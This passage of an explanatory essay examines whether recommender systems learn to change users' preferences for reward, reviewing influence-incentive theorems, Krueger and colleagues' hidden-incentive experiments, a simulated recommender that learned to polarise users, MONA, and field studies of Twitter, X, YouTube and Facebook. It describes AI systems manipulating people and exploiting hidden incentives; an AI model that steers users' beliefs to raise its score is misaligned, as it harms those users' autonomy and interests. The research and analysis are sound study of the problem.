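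That last condition is a weakness of the definition, because it is often unclear what counts as inaction for a feed. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The definition is also broad enough to cover changes that are only side effects of a high-scoring policy, and systems that prevent change, such as a feed that keeps a child watching cartoons she would otherwise have outgrown. An influence incentive in this sense can be good, bad or harmless.

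### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, who is in either his natural state or an influenced one. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to or keeps him in his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy content at −100. Once influenced, he values being shown conspiracy content at 100 and being left alone at −100.

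If the system does nothing, it receives a reward of 10 at each step. If it shows conspiracy content throughout, it receives −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. Its total is then 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing, and 100 after three, compared with 30. So for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Bob in his natural state objects to this even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, so he would value the three steps at −300.

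One could object that these numbers decide the result in advance. If Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should value it much lower than −100, and lower still when the horizon is long, because he would have to live with it for longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets natural Bob choose his numbers strategically to block the change. Influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers to bring it about, natural Bob could lower his again, and the process would never end. They also point out that adding up real-time rewards assumes that 100 points for one Bob are worth the same as 100 points for the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. Anyone who accepts this assumption may conclude that influencing Bob is right. But this disagreement is about whether the outcome is good. It doesn't affect the argument that an optimiser would produce it, because a feed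 that counts clicks adds them up whether or not the assumption is justified.

### When influence always pays in the long run

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic of these examples. Let θ_A be the person's original preference state and θ_B the changed one. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step when the system follows policy π from state s and preference state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s_B the state just after the change, and Π_A the set of policies that never bring the change about. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

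r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ in Π_A. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive. In words, if the changed person yields more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system with a long enough horizon does best by changing her.

The proof relies on the change causing only a one-time loss. The advantage is more than ε per step, so over a long enough horizon the accumulated advantage must exceed that loss. In the tractor example the long-run difference is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 clicks per item, so the theorem applies, and the arithmetic above shows that 37 items are enough.

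The theorem holds only under restrictive assumptions. There are exactly two preference states and finitely many external states, and everything is deterministic. The person's preferences change only if the system takes a particular action in a state that it can reach, and once they have changed they can never change back.

Without the assumption about chance, the strategy may simply need a longer horizon. If one user in ten becomes a fan after twenty tractor videos, and the feed goes back to varied items for the other nine, the average gain falls to 0.005 clicks per item. The feed then needs 160 further items to make up the lost clicks, instead of 16. The assumption that the fan never changes back matters more. If she eventually loses interest and the feed has to start again with twenty unpopular videos, her enthusiasm must last for more than 16 items for the strategy to gain clicks overall,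 however long the horizon. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case either, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing. Influencing him is still worthwhile because the system gives up nothing extra to keep him influenced.

The theorem also assumes premise 3, since its main condition is that the changed person is worth more to the system in the long run. It describes the best possible policy, so it doesn't show whether any real training process would find that policy. It does show that when changes last, a modest permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss the system takes to make them. Even a large loss therefore protects people from being changed only by systems with short horizons.

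### Users who train the algorithm

A serious objection to premise 2 is that users also act on the system, which the discussion so far has left out. If people notice what a feed is doing and adjust their clicks in response, they may be able to stop it from changing them.

There is good evidence that people adjust their clicks. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. In a second listening session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. The researchers controlled the songs so differences in behaviour would reflect what people believed about the algorithm. Participants who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes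 pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from the others on almost every measure.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this kind of thing on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much more of it. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

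These results complicate the argument more than they refute it. Premise 2 requires only that the system can change how people respond, and the experiment shows that even a description of the algorithm can do this. But the participants' taste in music may not have changed. A change in someone's clicks is therefore poor evidence that her preferences have changed, and a feed could temporarily raise its score by teaching users which buttons to press.

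Some users may also directly resist changes to their tastes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their innate preferences from changing much. For example, the tractor fan could have skipped every third video instead of watching twenty in a row.

Resistance of this kind takes foresight, and Shirali (2025) calculates how much in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In his model, a rational part of the user decides whether to open an item, an impulsive part decides how long she stays, and the algorithm maximises the time she spends. Suppose a tempting clip holds her for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 10. If she opens everything, the algorithm will show her tempting clips. To make them yield less viewing time on average than the rewarding ones, she has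 to open fewer than half of them, and she gives up whatever enjoyment each refused clip would have brought.

Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. Let r_b be her reward from a rewarding clip and r_a her smaller reward from a tempting one. When other users' behaviour has made tempting clips the algorithm's default, she will refuse them only if her effective horizon is longer than

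r_b / (r_b − r_a)

steps. With rewards of 10 and 8, this is 5 steps. With rewards of 10 and 9.5, it is 20, because she gains so little at each step from steering the algorithm. A user who looks less far ahead than this opens all the tempting clips, and the algorithm in effect aligns her with its own objective. Shirali finds that a small button for signalling disinterest would help, even if pressing it costs the user some effort. With the clip lengths above, rewards of 10 and 8, and a button that costs her 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

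Users can also act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies groups whose members agree to give a positive rating to items they would otherwise rate at zero. If the platform's utility is the total of all ratings, this strategy gives it a higher utility than honest ratings would, so such a platform has little reason to stop the group. It has more reason to discourage a user who steers its recommendations by refusing to click, because this lowers its score, at least for a while.

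Shirali assumes that the user knows what is good for her and that her interests stay fixed throughout a session. His model shows when she can make a feed serve the interests she already has, but leaves out the possibility that the feed changes them. Strategic skill protects her much less if it does. She can refuse the first few videos if she sees the change coming, but once her interests have changed, she will use the same skill to get more of what she now wants. For example, Bob would train the feed to keep showing him the conspiracy once he believed in it.

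## Influence as a means to a higher score and influence as a side effect

Suppose a feed shows someone extreme political items for a year and her views become extreme. Russell's argument would explain this by the feed showing her those items because changing her views made her more profitable. But she may have clicked on such items from the start. In that case, the feed showed them because she already clicked on them, and the change in her views played no part in the selection.

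zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem for Russell's claim. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences, but doubted that existing systems did. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably disappear in the noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. A commenter called reallyeli then suggested the simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. This may make them more extreme, and the process may reinforce itself, but the change is a by-product.

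### Two explanations for the same feed

Suppose a user clicks on 10% of varied items and 12% of partisan ones. Seeing twenty partisan items in a row makes her a partisan, and she then clicks on 15% of them. A feed with a horizon of one item shows her partisan items because 12% is more than 10%. A feed with a horizon of a hundred items also shows her partisan items, because their expected total is 20 × 0.12 + 80 × 0.15 = 14.4 clicks, compared with 10 for varied items. Both feeds show the same items and change her in the same way, so nobody could tell from the logs which feed had which horizon.

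The second feed would choose partisan items even if they had no lasting effect on the user, because a hundred of them would still bring 12 clicks, which is more than 10. Her conversion adds 2.4 clicks to the score but doesn't affect which items the feed chooses. The tractor videos, by contrast, lost clicks at first, and only the change in the user made up for the loss.

reallyeli proposed a test based on this difference. Give the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on, but that makes those who do click more polarised. For example, suppose that political commentary gets clicks 12% of the time and changes nobody. Interviews with a conspiracy theorist get only 8% for the first twenty items, but then the user is hooked and clicks on 15%. The interviews lose 0.8 clicks at first and then gain 0.03 per item, so they are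 ahead after 27 more items. Over a hundred items they bring 13.6 clicks against 12. A feed selected only for immediate clicks has no reason to show the interviews. If a feed goes on showing them, the simpler explanation fails, unless something else accounts for it, such as a rule that requires variety or an error in the feed's predictions.

The test can also run in the other direction, by removing the effect on users and seeing whether the feed changes. reallyeli asked whether training would still select a feed full of extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable, and guessed that it would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar question to formally define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because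 it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Suppose the interviews stopped converting people. If the feed then dropped the interviews, it had been showing them because of the conversions. In the first example, the feed would keep the partisan items even if they converted no one, so the conversion there was a side effect.

Engineers would have to retrain the feed before looking for a difference. Kenton and colleagues explain why with the example of a thermostat. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on, but designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a trained policy does not adapt on its own. The adaptation happens during training, so the test applies to the policy and its training process together.

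The test is hard to run on a real platform because nobody can remove an item's lasting effects on people. Researchers can remove those effects in a simulation, or they could look for groups of users whom the interviews affect to different degrees. zdgroff suggested a more practical experiment, in which one group uses a recommender, another doesn't, and researchers then check whether the first group has become more predictable. That could show that a recommender changes people but, as reallyeli replied, it would not show why the algorithm recommends what it does.

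### Whether the difference matters

Another commenter, SamClarke, questioned whether this matters. A company deploys the model that did best in training, so if changing users is a good way to do well, training may select a model that changes them, whether or not the model "intends" anything. SamClarke is right about intention, and a user with newly extreme views is no better off if those views were a by-product. But reallyeli was asking whether the effect on users is part of the reason that this model did best, which doesn't depend on intention.

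Whether influence is a means or a side effect affects which remedies work. Suppose the company in the first example subtracts 0.03 from the score of every partisan item. For the feed with a horizon of one item, the value of a partisan item falls from 0.12 to 0.09, so it switches to varied items and the user keeps her old views. The feed with a horizon of a hundred items still gets 20 × 0.09 + 80 × 0.12 = 11.4 from partisan items, so it keeps showing them. The penalty removes influence that is a side effect, but it is too small to remove influence that raises later scores. Banning partisan items would stop both feeds from showing them, but the second could then raise its score by finding other material that converts people.

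The difference also matters more as systems become more capable. A better recommender matches people's present tastes more accurately, and the side effects could push people in any direction. But if changing people raises the score, a more capable optimiser will find easier ways to do it, all of which will push people towards whatever scores well.

Side effects can also be profitable. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe how this could happen. Recommenders learn from behaviour that their own recommendations have already shaped, so they tend to push the same popular items to everyone. People come to like what they see often, so users become more alike and easier to predict. This benefits the system's owners, though it is often unintended. If a company then keeps whichever version of its recommender earns the most, a version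 can survive because of a change that began as a side effect.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Some researchers try to work out, before a system is trained, whether it could gain from influencing people. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which show a decision problem with an arrow from each cause to its effects. One node stands for the system's decision and another for its utility, which is what training maximises. The paper's diagram of a feed has an arrow from the choice of posts directly to clicks, another from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to clicks.

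They say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on some variable X, such as the user's opinions, if

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

under every optimal policy. Here U is the utility, and U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if X took the value that decision d would give it while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. In other words, would it make a difference to the score if the feed could choose its effect on the user's opinions separately from everything else it does? Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

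This definition leaves out pure side effects, whereas the influence incentive defined earlier includes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates the difference with an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. If random actions change a person's preferences, every best-scoring policy changes her preferences, so there is an influence incentive. But no arrow leads from her preferences to the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The paper argues for the wider definition because accidental changes to people can be harmful.

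Neither definition settles the dispute between Russell and reallyeli. In the first example, the user's opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, and converting her raises the long-horizon feed's score. That feed has an instrumental control incentive, even though it would show the same items if they converted nobody. The definition separates changes that affect the score from changes that don't, but it doesn't show whether a change explains the system's choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an older account of intention is more refined here, because it picks out only the variables that determine what the best policy does. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing them requires knowing the causal structure.

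It can be hard to get the structure right. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for her actual clicks. In the diagram, no path then leads through her changed opinions to the score. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how engineers build the model. If they train it on past clicks, as is common, its predictions already include the effects of posts on people. If people began to react differently to posts, the predictions would change, and so would the feed's choices, which is the sign of goal-directed influence in the adaptation test. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, for instance by learning from posts offered one at a time. But the same diagram fits both the safe version and the unsafe one, so it can't show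 on its own which one a company has built.

### Clickbait, teaching and partisan news

An incentive to influence people is not the same as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four things:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it reasons or plans about how the influence serves its objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
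- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The table applies these to three familiar kinds of influence.

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait in a feed | Yes, the next click | Unclear, since the feed may only have learned that sensational words get clicks | High, because the headline misleads | Usually small: wasted time and lost trust |
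| A persuasive teacher | Yes, if her school judges her by what pupils learn | Yes | Low, because pupils know what she is trying to do | Usually none |
| A partisan news channel | Yes, if converts watch more | Plausible but hard to prove | Partial, since viewers may know its slant but not what it leaves out | Disputed |

A teacher can have the incentive and the intent to change minds without manipulating anyone, so these can't be enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. The software has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.

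Covertness distinguishes the teacher from the clickbait much better. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. The second claim seems too strong. A person who sees through an advertisement and resents it is not coerced, because she can still ignore it. The paper itself cites a narrower definition, in which coercion leaves someone with only one acceptable option.

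Harm is the hardest to judge, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise and deciding which is better. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registration, largely through inertia, and people disagree about whether this is a beneficial manipulation or an affront to autonomy. People are likely to judge the news channel according to their own politics. It may also be unclear whether the channel changed anyone's views, because driving moderate viewers away would make its average viewer more partisan even if nobody changed their mind.

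In the forum discussion, Ozzie Gooen used news channels to support a weaker version of Russell's claim. If channels change people's preferences, an algorithm that sends people to those channels also changes their preferences, without any new mechanism. zdgroff replied that the channels might be supplying information or misinformation instead of changing what people want, and that their effects probably take prolonged exposure. An algorithm would have to recommend many videos to have such an effect, and the clicks on those videos should matter far more to its score than any later change in the viewer. This is a good reason to expect influence to be a side effect when a feed has a short horizon, but the reason is weaker if the horizon covers months of later clicks.

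### Incentives that a short horizon hides

A feed that counts only the next click can't gain from a change in its users that would bring more clicks next month. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how reliable a safeguard this short horizon is. It defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would improve performance, hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn. A short horizon hides the incentive to change users without removing it, so some other change to the training could reveal it.

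They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now than cooperating, but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner should defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own situation later.

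With ordinary training, the learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the training process regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still maximised only its current reward, but large populations with short intervals between replacements often ended up cooperating, because selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward. A second test, in which learners predicted random numbers, showed the same pattern. Learners could make future numbers easier to predict by giving a worse prediction now, and with the outer loop they often did.

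Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer effective horizon was not the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suspected that cooperation goes together with high rewards because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. They tested this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They used no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time. This required a specially chosen starting point, without which it always defected. Still, the result shows that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

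They also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users return more often if the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with population-based training changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, they changed users less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

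The toy recommender is weak evidence about real feeds. Krueger and colleagues designed it so that every recommendation changes users, and they describe it as an extremely crude representation of reality. The results also held only when the mix of users changed faster than individual interests. The experiment does show that an outer loop can increase how much a recommender changes its users without anyone altering the objective. Companies also have outer loops, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push even a recommender with short-term metrics towards long-term strategies that raise profits. A company probably makes far fewer such selections than population-based training does, so the pressure may be much weaker.

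Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to whichever learner came next. This reduced cooperation to near its normal level in most cases, although learners in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Moving the learners didn't work in the news recommender, probably because the users in different copies had come to differ and needed different recommendations.

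Hiding the incentive also does not prevent side effects. The feed with a horizon of one item still turned its user into a partisan, because partisan items immediately got more clicks. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people may still change them incidentally. They don't think the system should be rewarded for keeping people as they are, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

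### Longer and shorter horizons

Some researchers have advised short horizons to avoid influence, while others have found kinds of influence that a longer horizon removes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these findings by identifying three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system trained on ten-step episodes can't learn a fifty-step strategy. It also gives the system more time to make up any reward it loses at first by influencing someone, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence, because it includes later losses of reward that a shorter one leaves out.

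Clickbait is an example of this third effect. Suppose a user clicks on 10% of ordinary items and 15% of clickbait, but after one clickbait item she loses trust and clicks on only 6% of whatever follows. A feed with a horizon of one item shows her clickbait. With a horizon of two, starting with clickbait gives 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 expected clicks, while an ordinary item followed by clickbait gives 0.25, so the feed starts with the ordinary item. If it replans after every item, always with a horizon of two, it postpones the clickbait each time and never shows it. But if the objective counts only clicks within a session of fixed length, the best plan ends with clickbait, because the loss of trust reduces clicks only after the session is over.

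According to the same paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and tested the idea successfully. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to create an incentive to addict users. No recommender can addict a user in a single step, but one that counts months of viewing might achieve a higher score by doing so over time. Shortening the horizon again would remove that incentive and bring back the clickbait.

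The incentive for some kinds of influence appears and then disappears as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing her gives -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. With a horizon of five steps, influence totals 4 and leaving her alone totals 5. With six steps the totals are 10 and 6, and influence remains better up to fifteen steps. At sixteen the totals are 15 and 16, and leaving her alone is better from then on. A designer who found the influence at ten steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to five or extending it to sixteen, but would need to know these rewards to choose either horizon safely.

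A more recent proposal keeps the short horizon and puts the foresight into the reward. In *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training counts only the reward for the next action, but that reward includes a judgement of how good the action will be in the long run. Because the judgement doesn't use feedback about what happened later, training can't reinforce a multi-step strategy just because it worked. A feed trained this way would score an item by whether it seems good for the user over the coming year, without waiting to see what she clicks on. This would remove the reward for slowly turning her into a partisan, but not the reward for influence that works in a single step, such as making an item look better to whoever judges it.

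## Evidence from recommender systems

Russell's claim about social media requires both that feeds change what people want or believe and that their algorithms have learned to do so as a strategy. Most of the published evidence is about what feeds show, which can change without affecting what people want or believe. A smaller number of experiments measure opinions, but a feed can change opinions without its algorithm having learned to do so. So far only simulations have demonstrated such a strategy, because researchers can control how simulated users respond and measure how those responses affect the algorithm's objective.

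### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn that polarising users increases its reward. The simulated recommender makes thirty recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. It observes how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on, but not how likely the user is to click on the next one. A "strong left" user starts with a click probability of 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 each for centrist and right-wing articles. The other four users in the training population range from moderate left to strong right.

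The simulated users change in only one way. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises by a factor, up to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist user doesn't react.

During roughly the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, the trained recommender inferred their leaning, mostly by showing them centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles, which the users now liked much more than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and the centrist user mostly got centrist articles. The recommender did the same with users who were not in its training data.

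Like the tractor videos, the right-wing articles helped the recommender only because they changed the user. The recommender also didn't use a similar strategy on the one user it couldn't change.

How much the strategy gains depends on how strongly people react. Suppose the recommender has already identified the strong left user. Thirty left-wing articles bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. If each right-wing article raises her probability of clicking on left-wing ones by 10%, seven of them raise it to the ceiling of 0.75, and the total is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95. But if each raises it by only 2%, replacing even one left-wing article lowers the total, to 0.1 + 29 × 0.408 = 11.93, and the best policy is to leave her views alone. The strategy increases total clicks only when the effect is above about 2.6% per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the reaction on field research in which exposure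 to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified, and that research doesn't establish an effect of this size for each article.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained recommender with a crude one that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then stays with whichever has done best. The crude one earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful policy when a fairly harmless one was available. However, the crude recommender also shows a strong left user about three right-wing articles by chance. With a 10% reaction, these would raise her click probability from 0.4 to 0.53, so some of its reward comes from accidental polarisation.

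The simulation used a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, rather than the deep version that companies use. It therefore shows what the best policy would be if people reacted in this way, but a commercial system might not find that policy. A 2022 simulation by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which tested penalties for influence, also depends on assumptions about how users respond.

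### What deployed systems optimise

Russell's example is a feed that maximises clicks, but the large platforms usually rank posts by combining predictions of several kinds of behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Many platforms also survey users about individual posts and predict the answers, although engagement still dominates the ranking.

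*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google and YouTube, observed that most practical recommenders still estimated immediate engagement and ignored long-term effects on behaviour. By then, Facebook was already using a system that took long-term effects into account.

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The previous system predicted how likely someone was to click on a notification or to have a meaningful interaction because of it, and filtered notifications by a weighted sum of these predictions. The new one estimates the long-term value of sending a notification, Q(send), and of not sending it, Q(drop). The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification. The system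 sends the notification if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold,

where the sigmoid function converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

A user who opens Facebook every evening anyway is likely to click on a notification, so the old system would send it. The new system may not, because her activity over the following weeks will be much the same either way. For a user who is becoming less active, one notification may make a large difference by bringing back weeks of activity. Facebook retrained the model every day on data from people who had received its notifications. The model replaced the old system for certain types of notification after activity improved significantly.

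YouTube has gone further by applying long-term optimisation to the recommendations themselves. The 2019 paper reports live experiments on YouTube with a reinforcement learning method for choosing whole lists of videos. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system, fully launched on YouTube, that combines predictions of users' behaviour into a ranking meant to maximise long-term satisfaction. The system also assigns a value to what happens after a user ignores the list.

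So at least two of the largest platforms have used systems that count later gains, as the argument's fourth premise requires. This does not establish that those gains come from changing people. The notification system can gain from restoring a user's habit of opening Facebook, which is a kind of influence, but it would not obviously gain from changing the user's politics. Little is publicly known about current practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats the 2018 paper on Facebook as the clearest public account of what such infrastructure contains.

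### What feeds show people

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

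The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD each. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. The chronological feed showed tweets from accounts that the same participants followed, so their choice of whom to follow can't explain the difference.

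For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people said they wanted to see overall, but a poor one for which political tweets they wanted.

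Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by these stated wishes. The new feed contained less anger and partisanship, mainly because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, the result shows that a feed can become more one-sided while matching people's stated wishes more closely.

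A later study of the same platform, by then called X, found a similar gap. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values.

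Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's published weights count a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally. In a replication, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans but still negative for Democrats. If they are right, a ranking algorithm can fill a feed with material its users dislike simply by maximising immediate engagement.

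The evidence against YouTube is much weaker. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues created automated accounts that first watched the videos in a real person's history and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The researchers compared what each bot watched from then on with what the person went on to watch. On average, the bots ended up with less partisan content than the people did. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) reports that one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, concluded that someone who followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than usual. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video became moderate after about thirty videos.

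This result counts against the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extremism, at least in recent years. It can't show where the partisan viewers got their tastes, since they may have acquired them by following recommendations in earlier years. Bots also have no opinions, so testing with them can't show whether recommendations change people's views.

### Whether feeds change opinions

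Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead of bots in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. One version of the site offered two videos from each side, and the other offered three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the opposite side.

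The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12, but participants' opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but only two effects were statistically significant, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 in the conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched either a series of increasingly extreme videos or one that stayed equally extreme throughout, and which series they watched made no detectable difference to their views.

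These sessions lasted about 23 minutes. During the 2020 US election, an academic-led team working with Meta ran much longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related study, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

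The Meta experiment with chronological feeds switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also studied the effect of switching one on. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The table gives the effects of changing feeds, in standard deviations.

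| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

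The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant except the one on partisanship, while none of the effects of switching it off are significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

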